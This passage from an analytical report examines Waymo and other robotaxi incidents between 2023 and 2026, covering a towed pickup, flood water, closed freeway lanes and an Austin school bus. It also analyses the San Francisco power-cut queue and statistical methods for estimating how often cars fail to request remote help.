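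On 11 December 2023 a tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards through Phoenix, Arizona. Waymo's recall filing, quoted in Insurance Journal (2024), describes the tow truck as "improperly traveling straight in the middle shared turn lane". The pickup stuck out at an angle into the ordinary lane to the right. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) reports that a Waymo car hit the pickup, the tow truck drove on, and a second Waymo car hit the same pickup a few minutes later. Neither Waymo car was carrying a passenger, and the collisions caused minor damage and no injuries.

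Waymo's engineers traced both collisions to a wrong prediction of the pickup's movement, caused by the lasting mismatch between its orientation and the tow truck's. Most vehicles travel in the direction they face, but the pickup faced backwards and at an angle while being towed. Waymo's account does not suggest that the cars failed to detect the pickup, so they seem to have detected it but misjudged how it would move. Waymo does not mention a request for help, and the software would have had no reason to send one if it predicted that the pickup would move out of the way.

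The second collision is more instructive than the first. Had two people been driving, the second might well have been more cautious than the first. But two cars with the same software can be expected to make the same mistake in the same circumstances, and the first collision did not change the second car's predictions. The second collision came only minutes later, too soon for a software fix. Waymo began to send out a correction on 20 December, nine days after the collisions, which is quick for a software fix, and completed it on 12 January.

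Someone in the remote centre who looked at the first collision might have recognised that the tow truck was still on the road and directed other cars away from it. Waymo does not say whether its staff knew of the first collision before the second happened. It told the Phoenix police about both on the same day and NHTSA four days later. The formal recall, which covered 444 driving systems (NHTSA, 2024), followed in February, after every car had received the new software.

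### Flood water in San Antonio

Waymo's flood recall of 2026 concerns a car that detected flood water and drove into it anyway. On 20 April, the empty car came to an impassable flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. Miami Herald's *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* places the event in San Antonio, Texas. In its filing with NHTSA, Waymo writes that the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". It adds that the fault could cause its cars on faster roads to slow but not stop when they detected a flooded lane they might not be able to cross.

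The car's perception therefore worked at least in part, since the possibility of deep water made it slow down. But it did not treat the water as more than it could handle, and Waymo acknowledges that entering such water can lead to a loss of control. The case lies between known-uncertain and unrecognised, but fits best among the misjudged dangers because the car detected the hazard and underestimated it.

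Chow's rule for when a machine should act or ask gives an idea of how far the car's response fell short. If driving into deep water is 100 times as bad as stopping needlessly, the car should stop unless it is 99 per cent sure that it can get through. The phrase "potentially untraversable" suggests much less confidence than that. On a fast road, however, a stationary car may be hit from behind, which makes stopping more dangerous. If that risk makes a needless stop ten times as bad, the ratio falls to 10 and the car needs to be only 90 per cent sure to go on. The fault was restricted to faster roads, which would fit such a trade-off, but Waymo gives no cause in the filing.

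Waymo also does not mention a request for help. A car that has detected possibly impassable water knows enough to ask a useful question, and an assistant could probably have answered it from the video. The car did slow down, but it did not use the extra time. It would have had to stop before asking, because at 20 miles per hour a car covers about 90 metres in ten seconds, and even a reply that quick might have come too late.

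As a first remedy, on the day of the incident, Waymo narrowed the conditions in which all 3,791 affected cars could drive, using weather-related controls and changes to their maps. This did not improve the cars' ability to assess water, and Waymo was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed in May. Such a restriction relies on people using weather forecasts instead of on the car's own assessment, so it would not help with a burst water main on a dry day.

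### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's longest run of reported failures involves freeway construction. According to Waymo's chronology in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the first incidents were in Phoenix, where one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its operation dealt with closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

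Waymo says the cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. It states that the cars in Phoenix did not recognise the closure signs, but not whether the cameras missed the signs or the software misinterpreted them. Either a recognition failure or the wrong priority could explain the Bay Area incidents. For example, a car that drives between two cones to avoid merging traffic may have detected every cone but ranked the traffic as the greater danger. The distinction hardly matters for the remote centre because neither error gives the car a reason to ask for help.

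Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the Bay Area cars, said that before entering, the car "started freaking out as we got closer to the merge", where several lanes came together (The Washington Times, 2026). One passenger's impression is weak evidence about software, but if the car did drive erratically, it may have been switching between competing plans, which a monitor could in principle have detected as a sign of trouble. In the filing, Waymo does not mention any of the 13 cars requesting help, before or after entering.

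By 29 June every Waymo car that could drive without a person had new software. It was meant to recognise freeway construction zones more reliably, rank them higher relative to other hazards, and slow the car when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned construction zones beforehand and to allow "more Remote Assistance capability" if a car entered one.

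These measures differ in how much they depend on the car's own detection. Slowing down works only if the car detects that it may be in a construction zone. Extra remote assistance comes after the car has entered the zone, and Waymo does not explain whether the car has to ask for it or staff can initiate it. Identifying planned zones in advance does not require the car to recognise anything and might have been enough in Phoenix, but it cannot cover a lane that a road crew closes at short notice.

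The entries resumed in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports from Waymo's later filing that eight closed-lane incidents occurred between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The last three appear to be those in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), which reports that three robotaxis entered an active construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame. A day later, another Waymo car tried to pass police who were holding back traffic on Interstate 280.

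California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues the state's permits for driverless cars. On 11 November, it changed Waymo's permit to bar the company from the state's freeways, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. A DMV spokesman called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety", citing the repeated entries into zones with workers, vehicles and equipment. The ban covers testing as well as passenger service and will last until Waymo has demonstrated that its cars can deal safely with construction zones and emergency vehicles.

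Waymo soon suspended its freeway service in other states too, and on 19 November it filed a recall covering all 4,488 of its driverless cars. The temporary remedy is to keep them off freeways, and Waymo was still working on a permanent one when Rivers wrote on 30 November.

It is hard to tell whether the June software helped. Waymo lists 13 entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, about 2.4 a week, and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November, about 1.9 a week, which would be only a small improvement. However, the list of later incidents starts in October. If there were none between 25 June, when freeway service began to resume, and the end of September, the rate since the update is only about 0.6 a week. Neither comparison accounts for how many closures the cars passed correctly, and Waymo's freeway mileage may have changed a great deal between the periods.

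The 13 entries in the spring also fell on just three days, presumably because several cars with the same software encountered the same closure, as the two cars in Phoenix had encountered the same pickup. Counting each entry as a separate failure therefore exaggerates how many different things the cars misread. It also understates the danger at any one site, because a single misread closure can send several cars towards the same road crew. If the first car does not ask for help, a centre that waits for requests cannot warn the second.

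### Police officers directing traffic

Waymo filed a separate recall on the same day in November because of a crash on 8 May 2026. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*, an Italian news article, describes the crash based on the filing. A Waymo car approached a junction where police were directing traffic by hand, and it stopped at the line when an officer signalled it to. Cross traffic then passed between the car and the officer, briefly hiding him from view. The junction looked clear, so the car drove in and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction.

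TecnoAndroid concludes that the system kept no memory of the gesture. The sequence would also fit a system that remembered the officer but treated his instruction as expired once he was out of sight. In either case, the car saw the officer and understood his signal, but a few seconds later the signal no longer affected its behaviour. A human driver would assume that the officer was still standing behind the passing lorry.

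Like some of Waymo's cars at school buses, this one stopped correctly and then moved off too soon. In the Cruise and Tempe crashes, the cars also lost information they had already gathered. A confidence score for the current camera image is a poor safeguard against this kind of error, because a junction without a visible officer looks ordinary and the software can correctly assign high confidence to everything in view. A monitor would have to compare the present scene with that of a few seconds before and treat the officer's disappearance as a warning sign.

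Remote assistance could have been useful here, because the car was stationary and did not have to move immediately. Waymo's cars already wait for an agent's confirmation at some junctions with dark traffic lights. A similar rule could have required the car to request help because an officer was present, whether or not the software was in doubt. The agent would also have needed to notice the officer, perhaps by rewinding the video. Neither TecnoAndroid nor The Straits Times reports that the car asked for help on 8 May.

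Waymo began sending out improved software in mid-September and finished on 6 November. This fault took far longer to correct than the towed-pickup fault, which took about a month. TecnoAndroid attributes the late filing partly to discussions between NHTSA and Waymo about how cars should handle manual traffic control. Anyone who relied on recall filings would not have known about the crash in October.

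The attempt to pass the police on Interstate 280 also involved an instruction that no sign or traffic light conveyed. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that Californian police sometimes create a gap in the traffic by driving slowly from side to side across all the lanes with their lights on, so that crews can clear debris or deal with an accident. The Waymo car tried to get past and, according to Rivers, drove briefly on the shoulder before the police blocked that too. The Waymo presumably detected the police car, since it steered around it, but treated it as a slow vehicle to overtake. None of the accounts mentions a request for help.

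Hogan was also puzzled when he first met one of these rolling roadblocks. He slowed down and stayed behind the police because he reasoned that an officer swerving with flashing lights probably did not want anyone to pass. Cummings finds this kind of top-down reasoning lacking in machine learning. Hogan expects Waymo to learn such situations one recall at a time. That may work for rolling roadblocks, but it is unclear how many other improvised instructions Waymo's cars have yet to encounter.

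### Eleven entries and no collision

Waymo stresses that the closed-lane events of the autumn caused no collisions or injuries. The point has some force, because a car that strays into a closed lane can still brake for a worker or a parked lorry that it detects. Hogan supports the pause in freeway service but doubts that the attempt to pass the roadblock would have ended badly, because Waymo's cars are good at avoiding collisions. Koopman and Widen acknowledge that human drivers make every kind of mistake on their list of robotaxi failures. Nobody has published a comparison of how often Waymo's cars and human drivers enter closed freeway lanes.

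Eleven events are too few to show that such entries are harmless. If one entry in 20 led to a collision, the chance of seeing none in 11 would be 57 per cent. With no collisions in 11 independent entries, the 95 per cent upper limit on the collision rate is about 24 per cent. The true limit is probably higher, since three of the 11 entries happened on one day and may not have been independent. At one collision in 20 entries and about two entries a week, a fleet would have a collision about every ten weeks, in places where people work on foot.

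Construction zones also contain hazards that collision avoidance handles badly. A car travelling at 60 miles per hour and braking at 7 metres per second squared needs about 50 metres to stop, and a worker may step out from behind a machine closer than that. The car may not recognise a trench or a missing stretch of road surface as an obstacle. Road crews arrange their work on the assumption that the closed lane is empty. The DMV based its ban on the presence of these workers without waiting for one to be hurt, which seems right for a recurring and potentially fatal danger.

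These entries do not contradict Waymo's low crash rate, because a crash rate leaves out errors that end without a collision. Incident counts also depend heavily on how much a company drives. The Los Angeles Times found that crashes involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles had tripled in a year as the fleet grew, while crashes per million miles were falling.

### How an incident gets into the record

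All these cases are known because something went visibly wrong. Police were present at the junction and on Interstate 280, and a video of the attempt to pass the roadblock spread widely online. When a car fails to notice a child at the kerb but passes without harm, usually nobody has a reason to look at the recording. A car that meets an oddly marked closure, asks an agent and takes the correct lane does not appear in recall reports either. The incidents therefore show that cars sometimes fail to recognise danger on public roads, but they are not enough to calculate the share of dangerous situations that cars fail to flag.

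The filings may give a distorted picture of which errors are common. In most of them, the car perceived the important object but misjudged it. Such errors are easier to find afterwards than failures to perceive an object at all, so those failures may be more common than the filings suggest.

Some older incidents are too thinly documented to classify. Koopman and Widen mention a robotaxi that entered a junction on a green light and hit a fire engine crossing on an emergency call with its siren, lights and horn on, injuring a passenger. They also mention robotaxis that dragged fallen power lines and barrier tape down a street. Waymo recalled 1,212 cars in 2025 after 16 minor collisions with gates, chains and similar obstacles between 2022 and 2024, according to Fox 26 Houston's *Waymo recalls over 1,200 self-driving cars after minor crashes* (2025). A car may hit a chain because it did not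 detect it or because it detected it but judged the way to be clear, and these accounts lack the detail needed to tell which happened.

Waymo also dominates the record because it runs by far the largest robotaxi service in the United States and has filed several detailed reports. A company with fewer cars or less detailed reports would look better even if its software were no better. In the table, "none documented" means that the available accounts mention no request for help, though the car may have sent one.

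| Incident | What the car perceived | What it concluded | What it did | Request for help | Kind of case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, San Francisco, 2 October 2023 | Braked for the pedestrian, then lost track of her | That the impact had come from the side | Stopped, then pulled over and dragged her | Alert sent, but the car did not wait for a reply | Lost from the car's model, and collision misjudged |
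| Waymo, Phoenix, 11 December 2023 | A pickup under tow, facing backwards at an angle | A wrong forecast of its movement | Hit it, as did a second car minutes later | None documented | Misjudged |
| Waymo, San Antonio, 20 April 2026 | Possibly impassable flood water | That it could go on at lower speed | Slowed and entered the water | None documented | Misjudged, on the border with known-uncertain |
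| Waymo, Phoenix, 11 and 19 April 2026 (six cars) | Did not recognise the ramp closure signs | Apparently that the ramp was open | Drove into planned construction zones | None documented | Not perceived or not understood |
| Waymo, Bay Area, 18 May 2026 (seven cars) | Unclear whether they recognised the construction zone | Possibly that other hazards mattered more | Drove between cones into closed lanes | None documented | Either kind, or both |
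| Waymo, freeways, 1 October to 9 November 2026 (11 incidents) | Not stated | Not stated | Entered closed lanes | None documented | Unclear |
| Waymo, Interstate 280, 10 November 2026 | Presumably the police car | Apparently that it could overtake | Tried to pass, partly on the shoulder | None documented | Probably misjudged |
| Waymo, police-controlled junction, 8 May 2026 | The officer and his signal, until traffic hid him | That the junction was clear | Drove in and hit another vehicle | None documented | Lost from view, and the earlier signal disregarded |

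## Incidents in which the car asked for help

A request for help can fail because the agent answers wrongly or too late. Both kinds of failure are fairly well documented, because a car that has stopped to request help is visible to people nearby and the request leaves a record that investigators can quote.

### A school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up children on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The road has two lanes each way and no central divider, and Texas law requires drivers to stop and stay stopped. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, the first vehicle to stop was an empty Waymo car coming the other way.

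Three other vehicles then passed the bus on its own side of the road. The Waymo sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle went by in the lane beside it before an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo then passed the bus with the stop arms still out, as did the driver behind it, and there was no crash.

The car had detected that it was uncertain and handled the case well until the reply came. It had stopped in time and sent the right question, and it was under no time pressure. The fault behind Waymo's school-bus recall made cars leave a bus they had correctly stopped for, whereas this car left because a person told it, in effect, that it could.

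School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) attributes the incident to human error in its headline, but the NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. The NTSB's account does not explain why the agent answered "No", what the agent could see, or how long the agent looked. The magazine also reports that Waymo and the school district were running tests to understand the lighting patterns of stop arms. A strobing light is dark between flashes, so an agent who glances at the video might see it only while it is dark, but that would not explain how someone could overlook two extended stop arms.

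The ADS had little basis for rejecting the bad advice here, although the companies say it can do so. The car had asked because it could not answer the question itself. The bus was on the far side of the road and the lane ahead was presumably clear, so no obstacle gave the car a reason to reject the answer.

It could still have given its own reading of the signals some weight. Suppose, with invented figures, that the car puts the chance of active signals at 90 per cent and that agents answer such questions wrongly one time in 100. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is

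(0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) ≈ 8 per cent.

If passing a loading bus is 100 times as bad as waiting needlessly, then under Chow's rule the car may go only when the chance that the bus is loading is below 1 per cent. The car should therefore wait and ask a second agent. If the second agent also says "No", the chance falls below 0.1 per cent, provided that the two agents' mistakes are independent, which they may not be because both would be watching the same video. If the car had started at 50 per cent, a single "No" would have brought the chance down to 1 per cent. The NTSB does not report the car's confidence level or how its software weighs an agent's answer.

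Watching other road users for clues, as Marron and colleagues recommend, would not have helped either. Four drivers had illegally passed the bus before the agent replied.

### A red light in San Francisco

Koopman describes an earlier case of the same kind. A remote assistant told a Waymo car in San Francisco that a traffic light was green when it was red. The car entered the junction, and a crossing vehicle with the right of way was involved in a mishap. Nobody was seriously hurt.

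A crash report held by NHTSA probably describes Koopman's case. On a morning in January 2024, a Waymo car that had stopped at a junction in San Francisco began to move forward against a red light. A moped rider lost control, fell, and slid in front of the car. If this is the same event, it would not count in Waymo's comparison with human drivers, because nothing touched the Waymo.

Koopman uses the case to question the line between assisting and driving. He argues that we would normally treat whoever decides to enter a junction on red as the driver and blame them for what follows. He concludes that any remote assistance that leads to the car moving should probably count as driving. The ADS still steers, brakes and watches for other traffic, as the companies can point out, and this may be why nobody was badly hurt. But the car's collision avoidance deals with vehicles it can detect, and it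 relied on the agent for the colour of the light. Koopman also doubts that roads will get safer if companies can blame such crashes on "semi-disposable remote assistants", and he wants incentives that reward safe outcomes instead.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation contributed to a power cut that affected nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The cars sometimes asked an agent for confirmation before crossing, following a procedure that Waymo had introduced "out of an abundance of caution" when its service was young.

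At a single junction, it makes sense for the car to ask an agent to confirm that the signal is dark. Treating the junction as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns, is safe only if it is. If the cameras have missed a lit lamp, the cross traffic may have a green light and no reason to slow down. On an ordinary day, the agent's check takes a few seconds.

Waymo told the state's Public Utilities Commission that it had detected dark signals from about noon and that its cars had no notable trouble with them in the first hours. At about 5 pm, requests for help rose well above normal, replies slowed, and some cars waited at junctions for an answer. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. It was getting dark when the requests rose, which may have made unlit signals harder to judge, although Waymo does not give this as a reason. At a city hearing in March 2026, reported by The Voice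 of San Francisco, Waymo's Chinmay Jain attributed the surge to the scale of the blackout and the system's caution at fully dark signals.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted two minutes or longer and that, under the regulator's definition, a car cannot leave without outside help. Some accounts, including KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), counted the stops as cars and reported more than 1,500 stalled cars, nearly twice as many as were in the area. Waymo points out that some of the stops were unrelated to dark signals, since congestion and other drivers' behaviour can also hold up a car.

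City records show the harm more clearly. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stationary Waymo blocked an ambulance dispatched at 5:14 pm, delaying it by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire engine on its way to a burning building. Stationary cars blocked buses or trams in seven of the incidents, in one case for 41 minutes.

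The agency's records also cast some doubt on Waymo's account of a trouble-free early afternoon. The first firefighters to reach the burning substation, at 2:20 pm, found a Waymo car in the way and had to move it before other units could get in. The car may have stopped for a reason other than a dark signal, and the records contain no mention of a request for help. Waymo knows of two cases in which emergency workers had to move a car themselves, while the city documented at least four and believes that its staff, who had more urgent work, left others unrecorded.

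Waymo's hotline for first responders also jammed. Emergency dispatchers called it 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. At 5:46 pm the mayor, Daniel Lurie, texted Waymo's chief executive about the blocked fire engine, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). Most of the reports to the city came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended the service. The suspension stopped new trips but did not clear the stationary cars from the junctions.

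### How the queue grows

A remote centre with more than enough staff for an ordinary day can still fail when many cars have the same problem at once. If 70 agents take 30 seconds over each request, they can answer 140 a minute. If 1,000 requests arrive in a minute, 860 cars will still be stopped at the end of it.

The queue does not keep growing at that rate, because a waiting car sends no new requests. Suppose that 829 cars are all in the dark area and that each drives for two minutes after an answer before it reaches another signal where it requests help. As long as there is a queue, the agents release 140 cars a minute, so at any moment 280 cars are moving and the other 549 are waiting. The table varies one assumption at a time.

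| | Answers per minute | Cars moving | Cars standing | Average length of a stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 agents, 30 seconds per answer, a request after every 2 minutes of driving | 140 | 280 | 549 | 3.9 minutes |
| Twice as many agents | 280 | 560 | 269 | 1.0 minute |
| A request after every 4 minutes of driving | 140 | 560 | 269 | 1.9 minutes |
| One minute per answer | 70 | 140 | 689 | 9.8 minutes |

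Halving the number of questions frees as many cars as doubling the staff, and is much easier to do at short notice. The last row is worrying because five-sixths of the cars stay stopped when agents need a minute to make sense of a dark, crowded junction.

These figures are illustrative, and the real queue must have been different. Even if all 7,000 crossings had fallen within one hour and each had needed an answer, the cars would have sent about 117 requests a minute, which 70 agents could handle at 30 seconds each. So the agents probably took longer, or fewer of them were free, or the cars sent many more requests about the jams around them. Waymo has not published the number of requests or the waiting times. SFCTA (2026), the county transportation authority, notes that the company also declined to say at the March hearing how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

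According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some stopped robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others, so clearing a street could mean freeing particular cars in a particular order. An agent who takes the next request from a shared pool cannot see that order.

### What Waymo changed

Waymo can now mark a region as having a power cut, and the cars in it send fewer requests about dark signals. This need not make them less careful, because the marking gives them information that their cameras cannot. Suppose that one in 50 signals that look dark is really lit on an ordinary day, but only one in 5,000 in a known blackout. A car that must be 99.9 per cent sure a signal is dark before going ahead without help has to ask on the ordinary day, when it is 98 per cent sure, but not in the blackout, when it is 99.98 per cent sure. The marking will mislead the car at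 the edge of the region or once the power comes back, and Waymo's filing gives no figures for how well it works.

A long queue is also a reason to ask less often. Under Chow's rule, a car that normally needs to be 99.9 per cent sure to act without asking needs to be only 99 per cent sure once the wait has made asking ten times as harmful. A car that blocks an ambulance for 40 minutes has probably passed that point, but it will lower its threshold only if the software takes account of the wait and of who is stuck behind the car. Developers who lower the threshold for a surge would also have to remember to raise it again.

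Staffing is harder to judge. Waymo told the March hearing that it had become better at bringing in staff during major incidents, but according to KQED it could not say how many people it had added. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Cummings argues that the federal government should require companies to keep backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. California's regulator, the CPUC, asked Waymo in May how it protects riders during major disruptions. It approved the company's expansion in August, according to its *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026).

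Cars have since blocked the city's streets again. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that Lurie asked for statewide standards in July, after gridlock involving Waymo cars on the Fourth of July. Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that Waymo paused its service there on 18 November because several cars could not get through flooded streets and were causing traffic jams. It is unclear whether the cars requested help on either occasion. If the cars in November stopped before the water, they did better than the car in San Antonio that drove into a flood in April, though they delayed far more people.

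### Getting a stopped car moving again

Waymo says that in more than 96 per cent of the 1,593 stops during the power cut, the car eventually continued by itself. Someone had to go and retrieve the other cars, about 60 of them. Waymo adds that one cannot always tell whether a remote agent's help was necessary.

After the collision with the nine-year-old girl in Santa Monica, who was able to walk to the kerb, the agent acted in a sensible order, calling the emergency services before directing the car out of its lane. The car then stayed at the side of the road until the police arrived, according to the NTSB. By contrast, the Cruise car in 2023 pulled over before anyone had checked where the injured pedestrian was.

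Recovery is slower when people at the scene need the car to move. San Francisco's firefighters first try hand signals, according to the SFMTA. If the car does not respond, they talk to the company through the car's outside speaker and microphone. If the company cannot move the car remotely, it can release the controls so a firefighter can drive it away. Each step takes a firefighter away from the emergency. Full remote driving might be quicker, but Tesla's operators, driving at less than 10 miles per hour, have hit a fence and a barricade while trying to free stuck cars.

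A minimal risk condition protects people only while the car stays in it. The Austin car was no danger to the children until it set off, and the same is true of the car at the red light. The Waymo that drove into a police-controlled junction in May had also stopped correctly first. A developer could require stronger evidence for leaving a stop than for continuing one, such as a second opinion near a school bus or a fresh look at the video before the car pulls away. This would make stops longer, which would have made the situation in San Francisco in December worse.

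Still, a car that detects its difficulty is in a much better position than one that does not. It is stationary, so there is usually time for a second agent to look, a supervisor to correct a mistake or a crew to drive out and move it. A car that fails to detect a pedestrian at 40 miles per hour leaves no such time. But the agent in Austin had time and still gave the wrong answer, and the patient waiting for the ambulance in San Francisco bore the consequences of a cautious stop by a car that was in no danger.

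## How missed requests could be measured, and what regulators require

In February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven driverless-vehicle companies how often their vehicles call on remote staff. He suggested counting sessions per mile or per trip, and asked what proportion of sessions changed the vehicle's driving plan (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). His office later reported that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene.

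The office wants these figures because they would show how autonomous the cars really are. They would be much less useful for judging safety, since a falling number of requests can mean that a car drives better or that it requests help too rarely.

### What a request count leaves out

In an earlier example, letting cars proceed at lower confidence cut an imaginary fleet's requests from 99 to 53 per million miles. The table adds two other ways the fleet could reach 53.

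| Per million miles | Requests | Requests where the car needed help | Share of requests where it needed help | Missed requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 99 | 9 | 9% | 1 |
| The car drives better | 53 | 4.5 | 8% | 0.5 |
| The car asks fewer needless questions | 53 | 9 | 17% | 1 |
| The car proceeds at lower confidence | 53 | 8 | 15% | 2 |

The number of requests is the same in the last three rows. Markey's question about altered driving plans would help a little, because an agent is more likely to change the plan when the car needed help. But the answers would barely distinguish the last two rows, where the shares are 17 and 15 per cent even though one car misses twice as many requests as the other. So complete answers from all seven companies would not have shown how many requests their cars missed.

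Counts of human help also depend on who does the counting. In a footnote, Markey's office cites an anonymous former remote operator at Waymo, who reportedly said in 2021 that he had to disengage the system and intervene about 30 times a day. Waymo had reported 21 disengagements for all of 2020, over more than 600,000 miles. The office calls the discrepancy unexplained. The two figures may refer to different things, so a regulator that wanted request counts would have to define a request precisely.

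### Defining the missed share

A more useful quantity is the share of situations the car would mishandle for which it sends no timely request. If M is the number of such situations without a timely request and F the number with one, then

missed share = M / (M + F).

This equals 1 − d, where d is the detection rate in the formula for residual risk. Measuring it requires deciding beforehand what counts as mishandling. A collision does, and entering a closed lane or passing a cyclist with half a metre to spare might too. A request is timely if the car sends it after stopping safely, or while it can still stop short of the danger.

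Unnecessary requests (F) are hard to identify because the log doesn't show what the car would have done if it hadn't stopped and asked. Requests prompted by real difficulties are therefore mixed with those prompted by harmless objects, such as empty bags. Missed requests (M) are even harder to identify because the log doesn't mark when the car should have asked.

### Searching the logs

A company can look for missed requests by reviewing recordings of ordinary driving. Reviewers can use later images to identify objects that were unclear at first. For example, they can tell that a yellow shape at the kerb was a person because the person turns round two seconds later. Software that processes the recording afterwards can do the same.

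Missed requests are hard to find because there is so much driving to review. Suppose a fleet drives four million miles a week and misses one request per million miles. If reviewers check a random 1 per cent of that driving, which is about 2,700 hours of video a week at an average of 15 mph, they will find one missed request roughly every 25 weeks.

Reviewers can do better by concentrating on suspicious stretches, such as those with hard braking or a high score from a monitor. Suppose that, out of 100 million miles, they check all of the most suspicious 1 per cent and a random 1 per cent of the rest, and find 20 missed requests in the suspicious miles and one in the random sample. That one represents about 100, so the estimated total is 120. But a count of one is consistent with an expected count of anywhere from almost zero to more than five, so the true total could be between about 22 and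 580. Most of this uncertainty comes from the miles that look uneventful, which would include those where the car failed to detect a problem.

Log review also misses anything that the sensors did not capture. If the reviewing software was trained on the same data as the car's software, it may overlook the same things, such as raincoats.

Replaying recordings in simulation can supply the figure for F. Engineers take the recording of a car that stopped to request help, switch off the request function in the simulated car, and see whether it drives on safely. They can also run new software on old misses to check whether it now requests help. Replay becomes less reliable once the simulated car leaves the recorded path, because the simulator then has to invent what the cameras would have seen and how other people would have reacted. For example, if the real car waited behind a school bus and the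 simulated one passes it, the recording can't show whether a child would have run out.

### Planting hazards and collecting reports

Testers can avoid the search by creating the dangerous situation themselves, for example with a dummy in a yellow raincoat on a test track or a worker holding a stop sign. They then know how many times the car should have stopped or asked for help. If it does so in all of 300 independent tests, the missed share for that kind of test is at most about 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Showing that the share is below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 tests without a miss. The testers should also include harmless scenes, because otherwise a car that stops for everything would get a perfect score.

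The result applies only to hazards that somebody thought of, so a car that passes every test involving a raincoat may still misread a pickup truck being towed. Developers may also train on the tests, deliberately or not, so an outside body would do better to keep its scenarios secret and retire them after use.

Police officers, schools and road crews notice problems that neither the company nor a tester was looking for, but their reports are patchy. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) quotes a letter from San Francisco's transport authority about unplanned robotaxi stops. The authority thought the reported stops were probably a fraction of the total, because few people are about late at night and many would not think of calling the emergency number. A car that drives past a hazard without slowing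 is harder to notice than a stopped one, because it is gone in seconds.

Cameras on school buses are a partial exception because they record the cars that stop as well as those that pass. A school district could use the footage to calculate violations per encounter, the figure missing from the dispute over Austin. The district would still need the company's request log to tell which cars had requested help. One car in Austin sent a request about the bus and received the wrong answer, but in the footage it would look like any car that passed without sending one.

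Comparing two incomplete lists of missed requests gives an estimate of how many are on neither. Biologists use the same method to count fish, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. Suppose a company's reviewers find 20 missed requests in a city, outsiders report 15, and 5 are on both lists. The outsiders found a quarter of the company's 20, so if they found a quarter of all missed requests, there were 60. The two lists together contain 30, so another 30 were never found. This works only if the lists are independent. A case where a car drives into a crowded building site will probably be on both, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

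### Thirty million miles without a missed request

Suppose a fleet drives N miles and no missed request comes to light. If misses happen independently at a rate of μ per mile, the chance of seeing none is e^(−μN). The highest rate still compatible with this result at 95 per cent confidence is the one that would leave a 5 per cent chance of seeing none. That requires μN to be about 3, so

upper limit on μ = 3 / N.

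Under the statistical rule of three, 30 million miles without a missed request would show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one per 10 million miles. A fleet that drives four million miles a week could cover that distance in under eight weeks. If the true rate were at that limit, the fleet would still miss a request every two and a half weeks on average.

The calculation assumes that somebody would have noticed every miss. If people notice only a share q, the limit becomes 3/(qN).

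| Share of misses noticed | Upper limit after 30 million miles with none noticed | Miles needed to show less than one per 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 per 10 million miles | 30 million |
| 50% | 1 per 5 million miles | 60 million |
| 10% | 1 per 1 million miles | 300 million |
| 1% | 1 per 100,000 miles | 3 billion |

A company that relies on complaints and crashes probably belongs in the lower rows, though nobody has published a value for q. The company could estimate q by slipping recordings of known misses into its reviewers' work. If the reviewers find 45 out of 50, q is about 90 per cent for misses of that kind.

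The same arithmetic puts an upper limit on the share of needed requests that the cars failed to send. Suppose that in those 30 million miles the cars sent 270 timely requests about situations they would have mishandled. If every miss would have been noticed, there were at most about 3 misses, or 1 per cent of the total. If only one miss in ten is noticed, there may have been 30, or 10 per cent, even though none was recorded.

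Two other assumptions make the limit look better than it is. The first is that misses are independent, but they cluster. Waymo's 13 entries into construction zones in the spring of 2026 fell on just three days. With clusters of about four, the limit on missed requests would be about four times as high. The second is that all the miles come from a single version of the software. A company that releases a new version every month would need a larger fleet to collect 30 million miles before the next release.

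### Recognising limits in standards and European law

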